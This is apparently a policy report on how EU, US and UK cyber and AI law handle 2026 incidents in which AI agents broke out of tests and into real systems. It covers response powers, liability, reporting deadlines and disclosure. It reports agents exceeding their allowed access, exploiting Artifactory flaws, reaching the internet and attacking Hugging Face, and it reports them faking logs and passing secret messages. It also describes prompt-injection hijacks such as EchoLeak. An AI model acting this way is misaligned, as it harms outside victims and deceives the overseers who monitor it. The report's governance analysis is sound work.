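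An AI developer does not clearly fit any of those categories. The rules could cover a developer that runs a data centre or that a regulator designates as a critical supplier. They probably would not cover an evaluator with rented computers and a few dozen staff. The government has moved to close part of this gap. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Whom the amendment covers in practice will depend on later secondary legislation.

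### What the teams can order

CISA depends on consent for most of its work. It helps organisations that ask, and companies share information with it voluntarily. Even when the Secretary of Homeland Security declares a "significant incident", the U.S. Code's *Declaration of a Significant Incident* provides for "voluntary assistance" to organisations outside the federal government.

CISA has a narrow power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce information. It can use one when it finds an internet-connected system with a specific security flaw, believes the flaw affects critical infrastructure, and cannot identify the system's owner. The subpoena can demand only basic customer details, such as a name and address, for no more than 20 devices or systems. If the recipient refuses, CISA has to ask the Attorney General to take the matter to court. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*,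 the purpose is to identify and notify the owners of vulnerable systems. Owners may ignore the warning, and CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* encourages critical infrastructure companies to fix the problem "but does not require them to do so".

This subpoena power could have helped somewhat after Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and 15 systems ran it. If CISA had found a vulnerable system among them that belonged to critical infrastructure, it could have traced the owner. CISA could not have used the subpoena to identify the company behind the agents on DseWiki, because it is for finding the owner of a vulnerable machine, not the source of unwanted traffic. CISA could still have asked the cloud provider to name the company, but the provider could have refused.

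The 2022 reporting law adds a second subpoena power, for covered entities that appear not to have reported an incident. The law concerns incidents "experienced by a covered entity", which describes Hugging Face's position more naturally than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own systems, so a government lawyer could argue that OpenAI experienced an incident too, but this would be a roundabout way to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

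European teams have more tasks but not much more power of their own. The NIS2 directive requires them to issue warnings, help covered organisations respond to incidents, and collect and analyse forensic data. They may also scan these organisations' publicly accessible systems without asking, provided the scan is not intrusive. But the directive gives supervision, including the powers to inspect companies and issue binding instructions, to a separate "competent authority" in each member state.

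A government can, however, put its response team inside the competent authority. A company that gets a request from the team then knows that others in the authority can turn it into an order. This could get transcripts from a reluctant developer, but it could also make companies slower to call the team, which relies on those calls.

Even the authority's powers fit these cases imperfectly, since they exist to enforce a company's own cybersecurity obligations. An authority could probably require a covered developer to repair a faulty sandbox and produce records of how it failed. Ordering the company to withdraw a model because it tends to break into computer systems would require a much broader reading of the law.

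In the UK, the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises and warns but is not a regulator, and sector regulators enforce the cybersecurity rules. The bill keeps this division of roles. BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge* lists the new powers the bill would give the Secretary of State, which include issuing national security directions.

The October amendment could go further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Smith is a critic of the clause, and secondary legislation might set limits that are not yet known. If Smith's reading is right, the amendment would come closer than any of the American or European cybersecurity powers to letting a government see what an agent did and why. AI minister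 Kanishka Narayan has separately promised a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, and told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks.

No national response team in these three jurisdictions can currently, in that role, order a developer to stop an agent or hand over a transcript. The 2026 cases suggest that the lack of a power to stop agents is less serious than the lack of a power to obtain transcripts. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI all began stopping their tests within hours of recognising the problem. However, OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, after agents had seized its package server. A power to keep the tests suspended might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if someone outside the company had known about the seizure.

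The lack of a right to transcripts matters more. Outsiders learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI invited investigators, on terms that let it redact non-public information. A company with more to hide could choose not to invite investigators.

### Helping the victim and investigating the attacker

American policy divides the government's response to a serious cyber incident between agencies. Under Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in 2016, the Justice Department, mostly through the FBI, leads "threat response", which means finding out who is behind an attack, gathering evidence and disrupting the attackers. CISA leads "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems and recover. Congress has since written CISA's role into the U.S. Code, including the task of identifying other organisations that may be at risk.

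This division makes sense for most attacks. The victim wants help and the attacker wants to stay hidden, so one agency can help the victim while another pursues the attacker.

After an unintended intrusion by an AI agent, the "attacker" may be an American company that calls the victim and publishes a report. The FBI then has no one to identify, and the company can stop the agent faster than any court could. Investigators still need to find out why the agent did it, whether it would do it again and who else it may have harmed. Asset response exists to answer technical questions like these, but the organisation that the directive would treat as the threat holds most of the evidence. CISA can investigate there only if that organisation asks for help.

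OpenAI could have asked CISA for help as a victim, since its agents had broken into its own infrastructure, but it would have had reason to hesitate. The law requires CISA to coordinate with threat response, and the CISA centre that handles incidents includes law enforcement representatives. A developer's lawyers might reasonably worry that transcripts sent to CISA for technical help would end up with prosecutors. How much they should worry depends on whether an agent's break-in can be a crime.

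### Whether anyone intended the break-in

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law is based on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. Section 650 does not require human intent for an event to count as an incident, so CISA can have an incident to handle even when the FBI has no obvious suspect.

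Johnson (2026) interviewed lawyers, members of Congress and former officials for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, an article on the news site CyberScoop, and their answers varied widely. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that defendants knew, at the time they accessed a system, why they had no right to do so. That would be hard to show in OpenAI's case, because nobody at the company told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and it did not connect them with the break-in until a week after the attack had ended.

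Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison is a good argument that the conduct was not trivial, but it also supplies the missing element of intent. Prosecutors can prove an employee's intentions, and courts can sometimes attribute them to the employer, but no settled rule attributes an agent's reasoning to a company in this way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, so its transcript contains something that looks a lot like knowledge, though not the knowledge of any person.

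The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, has ruled on a related question. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the ruling means that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but the person who uses it might. That leaves open what the user must have known to be liable.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks companies are running out of excuses. On this view, the first developer whose agents broke into someone's systems could say it did not know this might happen, but developers can no longer say so after several such incidents.

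Kajunju is right that the excuse is becoming less credible. But that may not satisfy the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that they are breaking into Hugging Face. Tucker (2026) also reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

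The argument from past incidents seems better suited to a negligence claim, in which the victim must show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* calls negligence the most likely basis for civil suits and notes that each new incident makes the next one easier to call foreseeable. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made the same point to Tucker using the example of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. A California statute also prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

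*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, states that existing AI laws give governments no authority to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so officials have to use investigative powers from other laws or go to court. A private lawsuit can also force a company to produce records, but the same summary reports that Hugging Face has chosen not to sue.

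In the meantime, the FBI could still seek transcripts through a grand jury, which can demand records on much weaker evidence than a conviction needs. Investigators could do this even if they doubted that charges would follow, but they have less reason to spend months on such a case, and the company has more reason to resist.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to Mills. Bailey doubts that amending the law would help, because hacking statutes are supposed to be technology-neutral. If such a bill passed, the FBI would have a much clearer basis for demanding transcripts. Developers would also have a new reason not to call CISA when they first suspect an agent has escaped, unless Congress protected their disclosures.

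## Who must report an agent-caused incident, to whom and how fast

Cyber law and AI law now both impose reporting duties, which can bring an incident to a government's attention without anyone having to prove a crime. Cyber law mostly requires the organisation that suffered the incident to report it to a national response team. AI law requires the company that developed the model to report to the European Commission, a state emergency office or, in New York, the financial regulator.

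### The duties in cyber law

Under NIS2, a covered organisation must report any significant incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to the national response team or the competent authority, depending on the member state.

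Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of hardware and software products to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and any flaw that a "malicious actor" has exploited. In July, two months before the duty began, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory. If the same thing happened today, JFrog could question whether it had to report the flaw, because the Act doesn't make clear whether an agent with no criminal behind it is a malicious actor. A sensible authority would probably treat it as one, because the flaw is just as dangerous whoever found it.

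The American equivalent is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic could all have told CISA nothing without violating CIRCIA.

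CISA invites voluntary reports and released a more detailed form for them on 9 November. According to Mascellino, the form has questions about malicious insiders, harmful software, hacking methods and attempts to trick staff, and it describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard framework for adversary behaviour. A victim such as Hugging Face could answer most of these questions. They would fit less naturally for a developer reporting its own stray agent, because it would be describing its own system as the adversary.

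### The duties in AI law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, so it fits the 2026 incidents better than anything else in AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta, which says its models also hacked real systems, refused to sign, so only the Act's vaguer duty applies to it.

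Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues explain that later amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems themselves to December 2027 or, for AI in certain regulated products, August 2028. They also point out that the duty to report applies only when one of the listed harms occurs, so a company need not report that its agent was hijacked if no such harm results. A model that a developer is testing for hacking skill is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would have mattered little in July even if it had been in force.

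Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois deadline in the table comes from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

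| Law and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU), in force | Affected organisation, if covered | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one more month for a final report | National response team or competent authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), reporting since 11 September 2026 | Product maker | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
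| CIRCIA (US), final rule pending | Affected organisation, if covered critical infrastructure | Qualifying cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |
| AI Act Article 55 and Code of Practice (EU), in force | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; under the Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, as appropriate, national AI authorities |
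| AI Act Article 73 (EU), since 2 August 2026, with high-risk requirements deferred | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days at most; 10 or 2 days in the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office if the provider also built the underlying model |
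| SB 53 (California), in force | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |

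All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This is the only clause in the state laws that might require a developer to report directly to a response team, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to posing that level of risk.

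### The clocks applied to July 2026

The next table applies these deadlines to the two best-documented cases. It includes laws that were not in force, to show what they would have added.

| Who would report | Law | Clock starts | Report due | Did the duty exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as victim of its own agents | CIRCIA | 5 July, agents found in control of the package server | 8 July | No, rule pending |
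| Hugging Face | NIS2 | 11 or 13 July, intrusion detected | Warning 12 or 14 July; notification 14 or 16 July | Yes, if Hugging Face is a covered cloud provider |
| Hugging Face | CIRCIA | 11 or 13 July | 14 or 16 July | No, rule pending |
| OpenAI | AI Act and Code | 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 25 July | Probably |
| OpenAI | New York and Illinois laws | 20 July | 23 July | No, not yet in force |
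| OpenAI | SB 53 | 20 July | 4 August | Doubtful |
| Anthropic | AI Act and Code | 24 July, three incidents identified | 29 July | Probably, if the breaches were serious |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | 24 July | 8 August | Almost certainly not |
| Organisations Anthropic's models broke into | NIS2 | 27 July at the earliest, when Anthropic began contacting them | Warning 28 July; notification 30 July | Depends on what each organisation does |

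Hugging Face's notification would have reached a national team at least three days before OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July. If the notification had named OpenAI's package server, the team could have called OpenAI. But Hugging Face did not need to name the server, and may not yet have found it.

Only the first deadline in the table falls before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI were a covered entity and the takeover of its package server counted as a qualifying incident, CISA would have had a report by 8 July, the day agents got back onto the internet. Both conditions are uncertain. CISA might also have done nothing with the report, because a company's test agents crashing its own server does not look like a national emergency.

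The two AI Act entries are less certain than their dates suggest. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death or serious damage to property, and a lawyer could argue that stolen code and credentials are not serious enough to count. That argument is much harder for a company that signed the Code, which has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches. A lawyer could also dispute how far the duty covers an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the European market, though the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol took part as well. The Commission has confirmed only one report from OpenAI, which concerns the German-language wiki.

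Under NIS2, a victim may not have to report an incident if the organisation whose agent caused it explains that the intrusion was a mistake. A 2024 EU regulation sets the reporting threshold for cloud providers and managed security companies, among others. For them, a compromise of customers' data is significant, and so must be reported, if they suspect a malicious act or if it affects enough users. Hugging Face met the first test because it found an unknown intruder and had every reason to suspect malice. A small security company has much less reason to suspect malice if Anthropic tells it that a model got in by mistake.

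### Whether the state thresholds exclude these incidents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the memo by Covino and colleagues, judged that the Hugging Face incident "likely falls below" the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. The statutes mostly support this judgment, though there is one real doubt.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury. Another is a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in July, so neither applies.

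The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law describes such a risk partly by what the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. But the risk must also be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than a billion dollars' worth of property, in a single incident. No published estimate puts the damage at Hugging Face near either threshold.

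The doubt concerns the rule on deception, which applies even if no one is injured. A developer must report when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear example of deceiving whoever monitors it.

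OpenAI could reply that the law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That seems weak, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute's exemption is narrower. A better reply is that cheating on a test, even by breaking into another company's systems, does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass death. That is debatable, because a group of hundreds of agents that breaks into companies and hides its tracks seems at least relevant to how likely a much worse attack is.

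California officials reached the same conclusion as OpenAI. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson later said more generally that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

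IAPS is probably right about how officials will apply these laws, though the text would support a bolder interpretation. Its claim is even more likely to hold for the Anthropic incidents, because Claude believed it was in an exercise, had not escaped from anything, and did not deceive Anthropic about what it was doing.

New York and Illinois will not much change which incidents must be reported, because the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois bill copy California's four definitions almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it does not help when an incident falls outside those definitions. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to report in doubtful cases. That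 reason would be stronger if the state had said that cases like Hugging Face are doubtful.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener's claim is plausible, though he was running for Congress on the issue and has an interest in being proved right. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of the controls on it, demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm, even if nobody had been deceived or injured. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

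### When the victim does not know

Cyber law is based on the assumption that the victim is the first to know of an incident. This was true at Hugging Face, where requiring the victim to report would have produced the earliest useful report, but not in Anthropic's cases. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until then, so their time limits for reporting had not started. The third organisation's time limit may not have started even by the time Anthropic published its account.

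For about three days, Anthropic knew of intrusions that the victims did not know about, and no cyber law required it to tell a response team. Among the AI laws in the table, Article 55 requires the developer to report to the AI Office and the state laws require it to report to a state agency, but none requires it to tell the organisation its model broke into. Anthropic contacted the victims voluntarily, and another company might have spent a month taking legal advice first.

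The reverse problem arose on the German-language wiki, where the moderator knew for weeks that something was wrong but had no duty to report it and did not know that AI agents were responsible. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. A victim could do so only after working out that the intruder was a frontier model, and the agencies do not have to read these reports.

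AI law also places the reporting duty on the developer, even when someone else runs the agent. The UK AI Security Institute discovered that its own test had gone wrong, but it is not a frontier developer. SB 53 covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, so any duty would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, which could know only what the institute told them. Irregular, which ran Anthropic's exercises, is not a frontier developer either, and nor is an ordinary business that deploys an agent it bought. As agents spread, the organisation that holds the transcript will often be a customer with no duty under either body of law, unless its own systems are also hit.

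A simpler rule would require any organisation that learns its agent has broken into someone else's systems to tell the victim and the victim's national response team, whatever the damage. With a 72-hour limit, Anthropic would have had to report all three of its incidents by 27 July at the latest. The rule would not have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI did not know its agent had broken in.

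### Passing a report from one body to another

Agencies that receive reports could pass them on to the right people, but the state laws don't require it. California's emergency office or Attorney General "may transmit" a report to the federal government or an appropriate state agency, according to the law's text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity. Illinois has a similar clause. New York's law encourages sharing a little more, since it lists the need to coordinate with other agencies among the reasons to share. None of these laws names CISA, and incidents below a state's threshold don't have to be reported, so the state may have nothing to forward.

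New York will require large developers to give the state the names of three contacts responsible for answering enquiries about the law from its AI office "or other governmental entities". A response team that suspected a developer's agent was behind an intrusion would find this list very useful, provided New York shared it and the developer accepted that the team's question fell under the law.

Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. If that rule had applied in July, CISA would have heard about the Hugging Face incident from the FBI within a day. The requirement would presumably also apply to CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce, if a developer reported a break-in to it. CISA will also have to make the reports it receives available to the appropriate federal agencies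 within 24 hours. If CAISI counts as one of them, it would learn quickly of any report in which the victim suspects an AI agent.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports. A company would file once through a portal run by ENISA, and the portal would send the report to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, personal data breaches, and the separate rules for banks, operators of critical infrastructure and digital identity services, but not reports under the AI Act. It would save Hugging Face some paperwork, but OpenAI would still file any report to the AI Office separately. Including reports under Article 55 of the AI Act looks like a modest change, and would let ENISA notice when two companies were describing the same event.

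NIS2 already requires response teams to inform other affected member states and ENISA of a significant incident. But the directive dates from 2022, before the AI Office existed, and its reporting article has no step for informing an AI regulator. The AI Office can ask about an incident, but only if it has learned of it some other way.

### What a report on an agent should contain

Even when an incident is reported, the report may be of little use. The state laws require a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in California and New York also ask whether the developer was using the model internally. Covino and colleagues complain that this information amounts to little more than a summary.

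Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to produce a three-part list of what a fuller report would need. They study agents that an attacker has compromised, but suggest that the same description of the agent could be used when the AI itself caused the incident.

The report should trace what the agent did over time: its messages with users, its reasoning, everything it read from or wrote to memory, and where its outside data came from. It should also record both the autonomy the designers intended and the autonomy the agent exercised. In Anthropic's incidents, a report that gave only the intended design would have missed the cause, because Claude was supposed to be working in a closed exercise with no internet access but could actually reach any company online.

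Investigators need to know which tools the agent had and which it used, with the exact commands and responses. They also need to know whose identity and permissions the agent was using, who delegated the task to it, and what it did to the underlying operating system.

Where several agents work together, the report should include how they were meant to interact, how they actually interacted, and the messages between them. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but they set up a message board. Someone reading only one agent's log would have had a poor idea of how the attack came about.

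A national response team could not read the July agents' 70,000 messages and files in the 72 hours the law gives the company to write its report. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items on the list should be mandatory, but they separate the evidence a company should keep from what it should hand over, which seems the right way to make the list workable. A first report should include the addresses the agent used, the systems it reached and whether it is still running. Investigators can examine the agent's reasoning later.

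Their warnings about leaks are another reason to keep the first report short. Full logs can contain trade secrets and personal data, and an attacker might break into a company just to force it to disclose them in a report. Their list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, which in July belonged to strangers. Sending those tokens to a government inbox would be a second breach unless somebody had revoked them first. An agent may also falsify its own logs, so they want companies to store the record in a tamper-resistant form. Companies will surely use agents to write the reports, and an attacker could manipulate those agents into revealing or hiding information.

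To protect confidentiality, they favour standard categories over free narrative, broad enough that nobody can identify the company from a published report. These categories suit statistics but would work poorly in a live incident, where the most valuable detail may be as specific as a server's name. Response teams would need a confidential version that includes such details.

The companies also have to keep the evidence long enough. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but doesn't specify that they must record tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may run out before anyone recognises a slow compromise. The rule has been postponed along with the other high-risk requirements, and it would not cover a developer's hacking tests even if it were in force. Anthropic found its April break-in after about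 three months. If it had kept logs for only six months and had not started searching until November, it would have found nothing.

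## Vulnerability disclosure when the fault lies in an AI agent

After an incident is reported, the flaw that made it possible still has to be fixed. Security researchers and software companies use a separate process for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the finding. National response teams know this process well. In July 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Japanese, Dutch and British teams published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to receive such reports.

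### From a private report to a public fix

Suppose a researcher notices that a payroll program shows other people's salaries to anyone who types a certain web address. The researcher, known as the finder, writes to the maker, which tries to reproduce the problem. If the maker doesn't answer, or if dozens of companies use the same faulty code, the finder can bring in a coordinator. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this work since 1988. CISA also runs a disclosure programme.

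The parties then agree on an embargo, a period of silence that often lasts between 45 and 90 days. It keeps criminals from learning about the flaw while users have no defence against it. Meanwhile the maker writes and tests a fix, and someone assigns the flaw a CVE number so that everyone can identify it. CISA counts more than 460 organisations that can assign these numbers, including some software makers, which number the flaws in their own products. Finally, everyone publishes at the same time. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* states this as the US programme's goal, because users need clear information that they can act on.

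This routine assumes that the finder wants to report the flaw and that the maker can remove it. How well those assumptions hold after an incident caused by an agent depends on whether the flaw is in software the agent attacked, in the product built around the agent, or in the model itself.

### Flaws that agents find in other software

OpenAI's agents found a series of flaws in Artifactory, the JFrog program that ran OpenAI's package server. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

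| Flaw in Artifactory | First known use by agents | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| The server would fetch outside web pages on an agent's behalf | By 26 May | Internet access |
| The server exchanged a forged login token for a valid one | 26 June | Administrator control |
| A separate flaw that nobody had known about | 8 July | Internet access again |
| The server could store an untrusted software image under a trusted name (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | A chance to run their own software on a test machine |
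| The server ran code hidden in a Ruby software package | 13 July | Command of the server and its signing key |

OpenAI's responders discovered the administrator takeover on 5 July and reported the token flaw to JFrog the next day. That was quick by usual standards, but agents had already been using the flaw for ten days. OpenAI also reported the other flaws and helped JFrog test the fixes.

*Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) announced JFrog's fixes on 27 July for cloud customers and those that run Artifactory themselves. The same day, JFrog published a CVE record for an authentication flaw, *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory* (2026), whose number it had reserved four days earlier. It is unclear whether this was the flaw OpenAI had reported on 6 July. ToolsLib (2026), repeating a report from the news site BleepingComputer, lists eight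 CVEs in a single Artifactory release that are credited to OpenAI's findings. An attacker who combined several of the flaws could do serious damage, but only where the customer had enabled access without a login.

An agent used CVE-2026-66384 to try to replace a trusted test image with one it controlled, so that it could run commands on the machine it was supposed to attack in the test. OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the replacement image. The vulnerability played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

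National response teams helped publicize the flaws. The Dutch team's advisory of 31 July, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), links to OpenAI's announcement. Spain's cybersecurity institute lists one of the flaws with a severity of 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-66014* (2026). These notices are the clearest public evidence of national teams' work after the July incident, though the teams dealt with the software, not the agents.

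So disclosure norms mostly worked. The weak point was that JFrog could not receive a report until a person at OpenAI noticed what the agents had found. If the team that saw agents online in late May had traced how they got online, a report might have reached JFrog weeks before 6 July. JFrog writes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". OpenAI's dates fit that claim only if the count starts when people noticed a problem, rather than when agents first used a flaw.

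An embargo is also less useful once an agent has exploited a flaw, because it protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. The July agents left their tools where others could find them. They put the malicious Ruby package in an account on an outside storage service, and OpenAI later had to remove publicly accessible files from that account. A criminal who found such files might have learned how to attack other companies' copies of Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and attack code that earlier agents had left in the server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

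One response would be to warn users immediately, with a temporary workaround if there is no patch. But a warning also helps criminals find the flaw, and agents can read it too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted a published exploit for a known Linux flaw, CVE-2026-53362, and used it to break out of a container. An early warning seems right when an agent has had internet access, because the exploit may already have leaked. If the agent stayed inside a sealed sandbox, the ordinary embargo is still reasonable.

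CISA could also add the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that have been exploited "in the wild". A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on how to reduce the risk. A transcript would be excellent evidence. CISA would have to decide whether an attack on a developer's own test server counts as "in the wild". It would make sense to count an attack that ended with agents on the open internet.

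### Flaws in agent products

Some flaws in agent products are ordinary programming mistakes. CVE-2026-100551 concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent with an iPhone app. OffSeq's *OpenClaw for iOS* (2026) reports that versions from 2026.7.1 up to 2026.8.11 failed to enforce a saved check on the identity of the server they connected to. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents' Token Balances* (2026) describes three recently patched flaws in x402, a payment toolkit that agents can use, one of which could have let a malicious service take an agent's entire balance. In cases like these, someone can name the product, identify the faulty code and write a patch, so a national response team can handle them as it would a flaw in a web browser.

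Hijackings are a little harder to handle. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an attacker hijack Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email. The coordinated disclosure went well. Researchers told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed its service, and both disclosed the flaw publicly.

But the fix closed one route in one product. Language models still can't reliably tell the text they are meant to read from the instructions they are meant to follow, so an attacker can look for another route. ShareLeak, in a different Microsoft product, has its own CVE number. A coordinator can keep numbering these routes as people find them, which helps customers find out whether they are exposed. A closed CVE does not mean that the agent can safely process email from strangers without supervision.

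### A tendency of the model

The fault may instead be a model's tendency to search other people's computers for answers when it gets stuck. Fixing Artifactory did not change that tendency. Two days after OpenAI reported the token flaw, its agents were getting online through a different flaw.

American law does not clearly exclude such a tendency from the definition of a vulnerability. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a security control. A model is software, and a tendency to test its restrictions is arguably an attribute of it. CISA's authority here is limited to vulnerabilities that relate to critical infrastructure, which would exclude some cases. The practical difficulties are greater than the legal ones.

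A programmer can find the code in Artifactory that accepted a forged token, but nobody can identify which of the billions of numbers set in a model's training led it to Hugging Face. It may also be unclear whether the behaviour is a defect. OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to be highly persistent, and the persistence that helps an agent with a hard task can also make it look for ways around security controls.

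CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for what a coordinator normally needs: the product's name and version, the conditions for an attack and, if possible, a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that others can repeat. Someone reporting a fault in an AI agent could name the model and describe what it did, but a demonstration might well fail on the next attempt.

Agents went beyond the UK AI Security Institute's test in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run carried the same independent risk, a maker that repeated the test ten times would have a 43% chance of never seeing the behaviour. It would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The real odds varied with the model and the instructions, so a maker with a slightly different setup might need far more runs, or might never see it. The maker could then close the report in good faith even though the finder was right.

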